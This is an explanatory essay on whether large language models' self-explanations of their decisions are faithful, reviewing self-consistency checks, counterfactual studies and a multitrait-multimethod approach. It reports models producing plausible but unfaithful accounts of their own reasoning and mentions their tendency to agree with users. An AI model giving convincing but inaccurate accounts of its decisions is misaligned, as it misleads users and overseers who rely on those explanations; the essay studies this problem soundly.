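# What agreement among different self-explanation formats can prove about a model's reasoning

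## What is a self-explanation, and what makes it faithful?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to a request. People use these models to sort documents, screen job applications and answer questions, and they can ask a model to explain an answer it has given. A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own decision. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) point out in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that this is new, and that previously a separate algorithm or a second model generated the explanation.

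A user can ask a model for a self-explanation in several formats. If the explanations agree, the reason they agree determines how strongly their agreement suggests that they are right.

### One decision in three formats

Suppose a model classifies the film review "The plot was thin, but the acting was superb" as positive. The table shows the model's explanation in three formats. A format is the form the user asks the explanation to take. The requests resemble those that Madsen and colleagues wrote for film reviews.

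| Format | What the user requests | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Importance explanation | A list of the words on which the verdict depended | superb |
| Redaction explanation | A copy of the review with those words blanked out | The plot was thin, but the acting was [REDACTED] |
| Counterfactual explanation | A copy with as few edits as possible that would receive the opposite verdict | The plot was thin, but the acting was dreadful |

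An importance explanation, which many papers call "feature attribution", can be a plain list, as here, or a score for every word. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. One record describes a Nikon D850 camera, the other a Nikon D750, and the model answers that they do not match. An importance explanation might score "D850" at 0.8, "D750" at 0.6 and "Full-frame" at 0.1. A counterfactual explanation might change "D850" to "D750", which should change the model's answer to a match.

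In a redaction explanation, the model itself rewrites the text with words blanked out, whereas with a list, the researcher's software blanks out the listed words. Madsen and colleagues set no limit on the number of gaps, so a model could in principle blank out the entire review. That explanation would be trivially faithful, since an empty review gives no basis for a verdict, but it would tell a human reader nothing.

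All three explanations of the film review point to "superb", but they make slightly different claims about it. The list and the redacted copy imply that the remaining words don't settle the verdict, while the counterfactual implies that one particular replacement would reverse it. Three different questions seem to have led to the same word, and that kind of agreement usually makes an answer more believable.

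However, Teofili and colleagues define only the explanation they want in their prompts and deliberately leave open how the model should work it out. They reason that if they prescribed a procedure, the experiment would measure how well a model follows instructions, whereas they want to examine the explanation it produces unaided. This is a sensible choice, but it means we don't know whether the model works out a separate explanation for each of three formats or works out one and presents it in three layouts.

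### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction in its current form goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg complained that language-processing researchers kept conflating the two, and asked them to evaluate each separately.

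Jacovi and Goldberg credit earlier work by Wiegreffe and Pinter and by Herman (2017). Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* separates "descriptive" explanations, which track the underlying model as closely as their form allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. Herman drew the distinction out of concern that researchers could favor persuasive explanations without intending to. People tend to trust explanations that match what they already expect, so researchers who rank explanation methods by how well users like or understand them may select methods that cater to those expectations.

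"Superb" is a very plausible explanation of the film verdict because most people would have picked that word. Now suppose the model's verdict depended largely on "but", which usually signals that the second half of a sentence outweighs the first. An explanation that named "but" would then be more faithful than one that named "superb", even though "superb" would look just as convincing as before and many readers would find "but" an odd choice.

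Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation. But none of the highlights would accurately describe how the system reached its answer, so an explanation's usefulness to people doesn't prove that it is faithful either. In their more troubling case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none.

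Readers are especially likely to make this mistake with self-explanations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. They attribute the plausibility partly to developers optimising models for coherent, helpful answers and to models' tendency to agree with the people they are talking to. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson but not a doctor who spots the flaw in it.

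Faithfulness does not depend on whether the decision was correct. Teofili and colleagues stress that the standard is the model's own decision process, so a faithful explanation of a wrong answer is possible and can help a developer find the error. If the model had called the film review negative because of "thin", then "thin" would be the faithful explanation of a poor verdict.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read is a simplification, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we will probably never find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input. An explanation that cites only the word "superb" leaves out "but", "acting" and any effect of the thin plot, but it could still capture most of what mattered to the model's output.

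### Why nobody can look up the reasons

We could measure faithfulness directly by comparing the explanation with the true reasons for the decision, but no list of those reasons exists.

People cannot supply a reference answer for judging whether a model's explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Volunteers asked to underline the important words in a review will mark the words they think should matter, which may differ from the words the model relied on. If a model's explanations match the underlining, that shows they are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

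Seeing inside the model is also not enough to show why it gave an answer. Many commercial models only let outsiders send text in and get text out. Outsiders can inspect every number in an openly published model, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The model converts the review into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text, including "positive". No entry in those lists records that "superb" decided the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such internal states as opaque to a human reader and presents a tool for translating them. One copy of the model turns an internal state into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training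 rewards both copies when the rebuilt state closely matches the original.

Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work, has used these descriptions to audit a model before release. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, as they acknowledge, so each description is itself an explanation that needs checking.

Researchers disagree about how much of this opacity will last. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Cammarata is far more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Its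 working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that holds up, the reasons for a decision are probably recoverable, though with difficulty. Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to trace how thousands of them combined to produce one verdict on one review.

Researchers also risk finding reasons where none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and obtained apparent brain responses from the standard statistical analysis. Méloux and colleagues describe similar artefacts in AI research, where common methods yield plausible-looking explanations even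 for untrained networks, whose internal numbers are still random. They recommend treating an explanation as an estimate with some uncertainty and testing it against rival hypotheses.

Researchers can experiment on the model, for instance by applying its explanation to the input and asking again, which is called a self-consistency check. Such experiments provide only indirect evidence about the model's reasons.

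### Reliability and validity

If an explanation is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, then judging it resembles a problem psychologists have long had in measuring traits such as honesty or intelligence. They divide the problem into two questions, whose difference can be illustrated with a bathroom scale.

Take a scale that always reads two kilos too high. A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on it five times and reads 72 five times. The scale has excellent reliability, which is how far repeated measurements by the same or nearly the same method agree. It falls short on validity, which is how far a measurement reflects the thing it is supposed to measure. Weighing the person another fifty times will not expose the fault. A second scale from the same factory will not expose it either, if the factory set both of them wrong. A balance that compares the person with known weights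 probably will, because it works differently and has no particular reason to share the error. (The faulty scale does at least rank people correctly from lightest to heaviest. A poor explanation may not be wrong in so orderly a way.)

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, make the general point that both reliability and validity require measurements to agree. Reliability requires agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity requires it between methods that are as different as possible. Since methods can be more or less independent of each other, reliability and validity lie on a continuum with no sharp border between them. Campbell and Fiske borrow an example from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, in which a historian can be reasonably confident about a past event when many independent sources agree,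 since sources that copy one another add little evidence.

For self-explanations, then, validity amounts to faithfulness. If the user rewords the request for a list of important words slightly and gets "superb" again, the repeated answer is evidence of reliability. Agreement between a list, a redaction and a counterfactual is harder to classify as evidence of reliability or validity. The outputs look different, which suggests different methods, but the same model produces all three from the same review, after the same training. The three formats might be different methods, like the balance and the scale, or nearly the same method, like two scales from one factory. Campbell and Fiske devised their matrix to help tell such cases apart.

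### Two accounts of the agreement

The formats may agree because each reports what drove the decision, which one might call the real-influence account. On this account, "superb" did drive the verdict, and every explanation reflects that. Madsen and colleagues describe how this could work. The same weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour, produce both the verdict and the explanation. While generating an explanation, the model could therefore in principle access or simulate its own classifying behaviour, an ability they call self-modelling. An outside explainer would not have this advantage.

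On the common-guess account, the formats agree because they all repeat the same assumption about what usually matters. For example, the model has learned from human writing that words of strong praise decide whether a film review is favourable. When asked for a reason in any format, it falls back on that general knowledge, and its answer need not reflect how it made this particular decision. It is like a bathroom scale that measures a person's height and displays the typical weight for that height. Two such scales would agree with each other, and their readings would be steady, believable and often close to the person's real weight, even though neither scale measures weight.

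Herrewijnen and colleagues give a reason to take the common-guess account seriously. Following an earlier argument by Sarkar, they hold that a model generates its explanation through the same process as its prediction, with no information about how that process ran the first time. Madsen and colleagues think self-knowledge is possible because the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation, but Herrewijnen and colleagues don't see that as a reason to expect it. The disagreement depends on whether sharing weights gives the explanation any access to the particular computation that led to the verdict, and the shared weights alone do not settle that.

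A common guess can also be correct. Madsen and colleagues note that a model's explanations might fit its behaviour without any self-modelling if the model imitates people well enough, both when it classifies a review and when it edits one. Their prompts allow for either possibility, since some ask how "you" would classify the text and others how "a human" would. On the common-guess account, explanations can therefore be faithful, but their faithfulness has nothing to do with why they agree. Each account may well hold for some decisions, since a model could have partial access to its own workings and fill in the rest from general knowledge.

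Suppose that training has left a model with a quirk, so that the word "acting" alone makes it more likely to label a review "positive". If the real-influence account is true of this model, the list, the redaction and the counterfactual will all single out "acting". If the common-guess account is true of it, all three will still single out "superb". The formats agree in both cases, so a user who sees "superb" three times cannot tell from the explanations alone whether they come from an ordinary model that reports its reasons or from the quirky one that guesses.

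## How is each explanation format checked against the model's behaviour?

We can't look up a model's reasons for a decision, but we can test an explanation by changing the input and checking whether the model responds as the explanation implies. If the verdict on the film review depended on "superb", removing the word should change the verdict. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), the preprint of the study discussed above, turns this idea into the self-consistency check. Researchers had long tested other kinds of explanation this way, but Madsen and colleagues knew of no one who had tested self-explanations with it.

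### Classify, explain, apply, classify again

The researcher asks the model to classify a text and then, in a separate chat session, asks for an explanation in one format. To apply an importance explanation, software replaces every word it lists with the marker [REDACTED], which keeps the sentences grammatical, unlike deleting the words. Redactions and counterfactuals are already complete altered texts. Finally, the researcher asks the model to classify the altered text.

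This last request needs a fresh session because a chat model's input includes everything earlier in the conversation. A model that was just asked for a negative version of a review might call the new version negative for that reason alone.

Madsen and colleagues use the same classification prompt for all three formats, both before and after the explanation. The prompt includes a warning that some words may be missing, and for film reviews the allowed answers are "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". Without "unknown", a model that could no longer tell the sentiment would have to guess. The check would work as follows for the three explanations of the film review, which the model originally called positive.

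| Format | Text the model classifies the second time | Answer that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Importance explanation | The plot was thin, but the acting was [REDACTED] | unknown |
| Redaction explanation | The plot was thin, but the acting was [REDACTED] | unknown |
| Counterfactual explanation | The plot was thin, but the acting was dreadful | negative |

The list and the redaction lead to identical text here. Whenever that happens, the second check repeats the first and adds almost no information.

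The standard for these two formats is also quite demanding. The prompt asks for words without which the sentiment cannot be determined, so the explanation fails if the model can still reach the same verdict without them. For example, a model that takes "but" as a sign that praise is coming might answer "positive" even with "superb" blanked out. The list would then fail, although "superb" may well have contributed to the original verdict.

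The check only compares some of a model's outputs with others. For this reason, Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness to the model's inner workings.

### Results from the models of 2023

Madsen and colleagues ran the check on four public datasets. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews. bAbI-1 has 1,000 artificial passages with simple questions that a person can answer from two words, a name and a place. MCTest has 600 multiple-choice questions about stories, and RTE has 277 pairs of texts for which the model must decide whether one implies the other. In the question-answering and RTE tasks, the explanation changes only the main passage, not the question or statement.

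The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. All date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models, so the results are best read as a record of how older models behaved.

For Llama 2 70B, the researchers also varied the prompts. They combined three phrasings (the "you" and "human" ones mentioned earlier and a neutral one) with two wordings specific to the format, such as [REMOVED] in place of [REDACTED]. The pass rates hardly changed.

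They discarded every input that a model had classified wrongly. Suppose a model calls a favourable review negative, and the researcher, going by the correct label, requests a negative version. The model could return the review unchanged, call it negative again and pass. Discarding such cases prevents this, but each model's pass rate then comes from a somewhat different set of inputs. The results also don't cover explanations of mistakes, which are probably the ones a developer most wants to trust.

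The most faithful format on film reviews depended on the model: counterfactuals for Llama 2, importance lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Counterfactuals from Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon's did badly on every task. Llama 2 70B's importance lists did well on RTE and bAbI-1 but poorly on film reviews, where Mistral's were far better than any other model's. Redactions gave results similar to importance lists, except that Falcon 40B was much better at redacting reviews and MCTest stories than at listing their important words. Larger models generally passed more often, but Falcon 40B did worse than Falcon 7B at redacting bAbI-1 passages, which Madsen and colleagues had expected to be easy.

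A model with good general access to its own reasons should do about equally well in every format on a given task. Llama 2 70B did not, which is weak evidence against the idea that a single accurate self-model produced all its explanations. The evidence is weak because the checks aren't equally hard. An explanation has to remove every clue to change the model's answer from "positive" to "unknown", whereas one sufficiently strong change can be enough to turn it from "positive" to "negative".

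The study also gives only limited evidence about agreement between formats, because Madsen and colleagues report how often each format passed but do not compare the words that the formats picked out for the same input. If the list and the counterfactual each pass on half of the reviews, for example, they could pass on the same half or on opposite halves. Even where both pass, they may point to different words.

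### Uninformative failures and cheap passes

One of the printed examples shows details that a pass rate leaves out. A reviewer complains that a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly is awful, that the setting looks American, that Kelly has an Irish accent, and that it is the worst film the reviewer has seen in a long time. Llama 2 70B classified the review as negative. Its importance explanation listed "awful" and "worst", as most people's would, but the model still answered "negative" with both words masked, so the list failed. Its redaction masked "America", "Irish" and part of Kelly's name but left "awful" and "worst" in place, and it also failed. Only the counterfactual passed, although the prompt had asked for as few edits as possible and the model rewrote nearly the whole review as a rave that called the film a "must-see".

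The list that failed is arguably the best of these three explanations. "Awful" and "worst" probably did influence the verdict, but the remaining complaints were enough to support it without them. The counterfactual passed because it was a rave review and therefore positive, and someone who knew nothing about Llama 2 could have written one.

Madsen and colleagues regard failures as less informative than passes, though for a different reason. When an explanation fails, the model may be unable to explain itself in that format, or a differently worded prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. Trying more prompts can make the second possibility less likely but cannot rule it out. They still consider it a significant problem if even one natural prompt yields unfaithful explanations, because ordinary users cannot tell which wordings work.

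However, a pass is strong evidence only if it was hard to get, and this check does not penalise masking too much. Blanking out the entire review would presumably pass every time. Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen, but milder versions can go unnoticed. In one RTE example, the task is to decide whether a news item implies that Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB. Llama 2 70B listed eight items as important, including Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which the article mentions only as rivals that had made similar moves. Its redaction also masked the three rivals, but left "Microsoft" and "storage capacity" visible. Both explanations passed, even though they covered different words and the rivals probably had no bearing on the answer.

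For counterfactuals, the equivalent is to rewrite the whole text, as Llama 2 nearly did with the Ned Kelly review. Such a rewrite fits the common-guess account, because a model needs only general knowledge to write a rave review. A flip is therefore better evidence about the original decision when the edit is small.

### Can a model flip its answer with a small edit?

In ordinary text, it is hard to find the smallest edit that would change a model's answer, because nobody can try every possible rewording. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by describing each case with only a few numbers or categories. In one task, the model uses a person's age and level of education to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. There are 80 possible ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could ask each model about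 all 1,920 combinations. The answers show the model's decision boundary, which is the line between cases that get one answer and cases that get the other.

They did the same for house prices (1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors) and for heart disease (1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol). The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

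For every case, they asked the model for a counterfactual under two prompts. One requested any change that would flip the prediction. The other requested the smallest such change and explained how the researchers would measure size. Their measure, Gower's distance, takes the difference in each feature as a share of that feature's range and averages these shares, so that 0 means identical cases and 1 means opposite extremes on everything. From this they calculate how far a counterfactual overshoots:

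excess distance = (distance from the original to the counterfactual) − (distance from the original to the nearest case that flips the answer)

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old and would switch to a high one at 38, with education unchanged. Ages range over 79 years, from 17 to 96, so the nearest flip is at a distance of (8/79 + 0)/2, or about 0.05. If the model gives a 46-year-old as its counterfactual, the distance is about 0.10 and the excess distance about 0.05. Mayne and colleagues average the excess distance over the counterfactuals that flip the answer, and separately count exact matches, where the model's counterfactual is a nearest flip.

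| Result | Prompt for any flip | Prompt for the smallest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate on the income task, average of seven models | 97.14% | 36.30% |
| Exact matches, average over all models and tasks | 2.89% | 14.9% |
| o3's mean excess distance on income, house prices and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

So the models could flip their answers or make small edits, but not reliably both. Under the first prompt, they often flipped the answer by making extreme edits, so from the flip rates alone we would wrongly conclude that they explain themselves almost perfectly. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Llama 3.3 70B tended to turn low earners into people between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree. That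 looks much more like a stereotype of a high earner than a report of where Llama itself draws the line between low and high earners.

Mayne, in a blog post that is also titled *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, explains why the overshoot matters. Suppose a model rates a man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease and would switch to low risk at 110. If the model names 80 as its counterfactual, the answer does flip, but a clinician learns much less than from 110. An edit that is too small is worse, because the clinician might prescribe drugs to lower the man's blood pressure slightly and find that the model's assessment stays the same. (Small edits aren't always the goal. Someone who wants a rough picture of all the inputs that would get a different answer may prefer varied ones.)

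Mayne and colleagues tested less damaging explanations for the results. To check whether the models' decision boundaries were too unstable to target, they reworded the income prompt 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed to flip the answer, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings. They also checked whether the models could calculate the distances by asking them to pick the closest of four houses. The o3 model was right every time and the two DeepSeek models were right more than 98% of the time, but the other four managed only 58% to 72%. The trade-off also persisted with three other distance measures, 20 rewordings of the request for a counterfactual, and more randomness in the model's answers.

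They also read 30 of one DeepSeek model's reasoning traces. The model compared candidate edits competently, but it did not try to predict its own response to them, and it often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that required such predictions, its flip rate on house prices rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%. They suggest that training is the cause, because standard methods reward knowledge about the world but never reward a model for predicting its own behaviour in a separate session.

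This is strong evidence that the seven models could not locate their decision boundaries, but weaker evidence that they could not identify which features mattered. A model could correctly report that blood pressure drove its prediction without being able to tell whether the threshold is 110 or 125. An importance explanation covers only which features mattered, so these results don't carry over to it directly.

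General ability made no clear difference among these seven models. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest of the four open models, had the highest exact-match score, 31.5% on the income task. Much stronger models have since appeared, and they may do better.

### The same check on ordinary text

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also test written inputs, using seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. They count a counterfactual as successful only if the model then gives the specific answer they had requested.

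The flip rate varied widely between tasks. On SST2, a set of one-sentence film reviews, six of the seven models scored between 84% and 99%. The successful rewrites had average edit distances between 42% and 80% of the length of the text, although changing even a few words alters a large share of a single sentence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model scored above 13%.

In their example from GSM8K, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then adds enough gummy worms to double the total. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26. Changing the 2 to 3.5 would have worked. Poor self-knowledge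 doesn't seem to be the only cause of this failure. The model has to construct a problem with a particular solution and then solve it correctly, so weak arithmetic would lower the flip rate even for a model that understood its own reasoning perfectly. A film review, by contrast, has only two possible verdicts.

The flip rate can depend heavily on whether the counterfactual is tested in a fresh session. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the original answer and the request for a counterfactual in the conversation, the flip rate on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86% for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B. The models were apparently repeating the number they had just seen in the request. Keeping the conversation sometimes lowered the flip rate, as with a DeepSeek model whose rate on SST2 fell from 92% to 54%.

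The larger of two related models had the higher flip rate in 12 of the 18 comparisons that their results allow, although their text describes the opposite trend. Similarly, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) finds a gain of about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. But a larger model's counterfactuals do not necessarily change the prediction, and *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports this for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

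Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried a prompt that combines two formats. The model first identifies the parts of the input behind its prediction, much as in an importance explanation, and then writes a counterfactual by altering only those parts. On DiscrimEval, a set of 70 hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan, the flip rate fell for all seven models, and for Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 90% to 47%. It fell for six of the seven on SST2, and the results on financial tweets were mixed. If the models had correctly identified what their decisions depended on, restricting the edits to those parts should have reduced the flip rate only slightly. However, the successful edits on DiscrimEval also became smaller for most models, so part of the drop there may reflect the trade-off Mayne and colleagues found between flipping the answer and making a small edit.

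## How does a multitrait-multimethod matrix separate validity from method bias?

The self-consistency check tests explanations one at a time, so it can't show why explanations in different formats agree. Psychologists face the same problem with personality tests. Two tests of honesty may agree because both measure honesty, or because both are questionnaires and some people choose the flattering answer on any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and comparing the correlations between all the scores. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move perfectly in step, 0 if there is no such link, and −1 if they move perfectly in opposite directions.

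### Why one trait is not enough

Campbell and Fiske's examples include a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats by more than one method, including an activity wheel. On the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at .87. Repeated measurements of hunger alone correlated at .83, and of thirst alone at .92, so the wheel barely distinguished hungry rats from thirsty ones. It may mostly have measured how active each rat was. A researcher who studied only hunger would have seen only the .83 and taken the wheel for a dependable measure of hunger.

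In another example, from 1934, schoolchildren judged their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The two methods' measures of the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16, while the classmates' judgements of different traits correlated at .63 to .78. The children's general impression of each classmate had apparently influenced every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect.

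The wheel and the classmates' ratings both suffer from method bias, because much of the agreement between their scores comes from the method rather than the trait. If two methods share a bias, their agreement reflects that bias. Measures therefore need both convergent validity, which means that different methods agree when they measure the same trait, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits do not agree when they should not.

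A trait is any property that someone wants to measure, and a method is a procedure for measuring it. For self-explanations, a trait is the influence of a given part of the input on the decision, and an explanation format is one method.

### An invented matrix for three formats

Suppose a researcher collects 200 film reviews that each comment on both the acting and the plot, and asks a model to classify them. The two traits are the influence of the words about acting and the influence of the words about plot. The three methods are importance, redaction and counterfactual explanations. The researcher gives each explanation two scores: the share of the acting words that it lists, blanks out or changes, and the same share for the plot words. If "superb" is the only acting word in the earlier review and "thin" is the only plot word, all three explanations for that review score 1 for acting and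 0 for plot.

The scores for acting and plot should not have to add up to a fixed total. If they did, one could rise only when the other fell, so they would correlate negatively whatever the model did.

The researcher makes every request twice, in different words, and the correlation between the two sets of answers is the reliability. The wording changes because a model with no randomness in its output would give the same answer to a repeated request and score a perfect 1. To correlate acting with plot within a format, the researcher takes the acting score from one wording and the plot score from the other, because a single unusually long list could otherwise raise both scores. Campbell and Fiske warn of a similar problem in a personality inventory that counts the same answer towards several traits.

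This gives six measures. The matrix below shows invented correlations between them, with reliabilities in brackets. Its upper half is blank because it would repeat the lower half.

| | Importance, acting | Importance, plot | Redaction, acting | Redaction, plot | Counterfactual, acting | Counterfactual, plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, acting | (.80) | | | | | |
| Importance, plot | .30 | (.79) | | | | |
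| Redaction, acting | .70 | .25 | (.78) | | | |
| Redaction, plot | .25 | .70 | .30 | (.77) | | |
| Counterfactual, acting | .45 | .15 | .45 | .15 | (.75) | |
| Counterfactual, plot | .15 | .45 | .15 | .45 | .30 | (.75) |

Campbell and Fiske name the parts of such a matrix with compounds of "mono" (same) and "hetero" (different).

| Part of the matrix | What the two scores have in common | Values here |
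|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonal | Trait and format | .75 to .80 |
| Validity diagonal | Trait only | .70 or .45 |
| Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | Format only | .30 |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | Neither | .25 or .15 |

A monomethod block contains one format's reliabilities and the triangle next to them. A heteromethod block compares two formats and contains a validity diagonal with a triangle on each side. Two formats are less alike than two wordings of the same request, and the rest of the matrix helps to establish how much less.

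### Reading it against the four criteria

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion, convergent validity, requires correlations on the validity diagonal to be significantly above zero and large enough to justify further work. With 200 reviews, any correlation above about .14 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so .70 and .45 pass easily. But significance is a very weak test, because the .15 correlation between the importance score for acting and the counterfactual score for plot also passes, even though those scores share neither a trait nor a format.

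The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. One requires each correlation on the validity diagonal to exceed those in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement, though they admit it may seem too obvious to need stating. The invented formats pass, with .70 against .25 and .45 against .15. They would fail if an explanation's score for acting depended only on how many words the model mentioned, because its score for plot would depend on the same thing.

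A harder test requires two methods to agree on one trait more closely than one method's scores for different traits agree with each other. Importance and redaction pass comfortably, with .70 against .30. The counterfactual passes less securely, with .45 against .30. If the two true correlations were equal, chance would still produce a gap this large in about 7% of studies with 200 reviews.

Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of differences between people probably failed this requirement. The best example they could find was a set of ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists by staff, by teammates and by the trainees themselves. Of the five traits they present in detail, only assertiveness passed throughout. A format that failed therefore wouldn't be unusual, but that wouldn't make its explanations any more accurate.

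Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of relationships in every triangle, even if the general level of correlation differs. The invented study can't test this, because with two traits each triangle contains only one correlation. If the researcher added a third trait, the influence of words about the camera work, each triangle would contain three. The researcher could then check, for example, whether acting and plot are the most closely related pair in every triangle or only in some.

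In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, an online guide for students, Trochim adds that reliabilities should be the highest values in the matrix, as they are here. Trochim says reading a matrix takes judgement, like a doctor reading an X-ray, because a measure can break a rule or two and still be reasonably valid. Trochim suspects this put researchers off, because many wanted a single number they could test.

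### What the lower correlations reveal about the formats

If the two traits were unrelated and the formats were independent methods, scores for different traits from different formats should correlate at about zero. In the invented matrix, importance and redaction correlate at .25 even across traits. Campbell and Fiske explain that when two methods overlap, every correlation between them rises, including those on the validity diagonal. Part of the .70 may therefore come from the overlap.

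Comparing correlations between different traits within a method and across methods can also reveal method bias. For importance and counterfactuals, these correlations are .30 within a format and .15 across the two, which suggests that each format has some bias of its own. For importance and redaction, the correlation falls only from .30 to .25, so the two formats seem to have nearly the same bias. Both ask the model to pick out words, and a model that picks many words in one format may well do so in the other.

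Campbell and Fiske found a similar overlap in a study with three methods: a personality inventory, self-ratings, and peer ratings. Because the same person completes the inventory and the self-rating, they considered the agreement between those two inflated and gave more weight to comparisons with peer ratings. For the same trait, correlations with peer ratings averaged .33 for the inventory and .39 for the self-ratings, compared with .14 and .16 when both trait and method differed. By the same reasoning, the counterfactual's .45 is arguably better evidence of validity than the much higher .70.

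However, the same model writes all three formats, and none of them is equivalent to a rating by peers. Campbell and Fiske thought that the most one can hope for in practice is relative validity, meaning agreement about a specific trait beyond what the methods share.

### The model behind the matrix

The usual way to make this reasoning precise is to treat every score as a sum. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, sets out the standard version, which in simplified form is:

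score = trait + method + error

For an importance score, the trait part is how much the acting words influenced the verdict on that review. The method part is anything about the format that affects the scores for both topics, such as a tendency to list many words for some reviews and few for others. The error part is anything that affects only that score, including chance.

If these parts are unrelated to one another, two scores can correlate only if they have a trait or method in common, or if their traits or methods are related. The shares below assume that the influence of acting words is unrelated to the influence of plot words, and they reproduce the invented matrix exactly.

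| Share of the variation in scores | Importance | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | .45 | .45 | .20 |
| Method | .30 | .30 | .30 |
| Error | .25 | .25 | .50 |

The importance and redaction scores for acting correlate at .70, with .45 coming from the trait and .25 from their overlapping methods. The importance score for acting and the redaction score for plot correlate at .25, because they share only the methods. The importance and counterfactual scores for acting correlate at .45, with the trait contributing √(.45 × .20) = .30 and the methods contributing .15.

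Counterfactuals are the weaker measure of the trait here, which is realistic. One small edit may reverse a verdict, so a good counterfactual can leave other influential words untouched.

The equation leaves out several things that could matter for self-explanations. One is bias that is the same for everyone, which Maul points out is missed when a method effect is defined by the variation it causes. If importance lists always named an extra tenth of the acting words, every score would be too high but every correlation would stay the same, so the matrix would not reveal the bias.

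Traits and methods may not be independent either. According to *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models*, researchers usually assume independence because it makes the statistics easier, not because they have good reason to believe it. In a counterfactual, a model can reverse praise for the acting by swapping "superb" for "dreadful", but it may need to rewrite a whole sentence to turn a gripping plot into a dull one. The format could then affect scores for plot differently from scores for acting.

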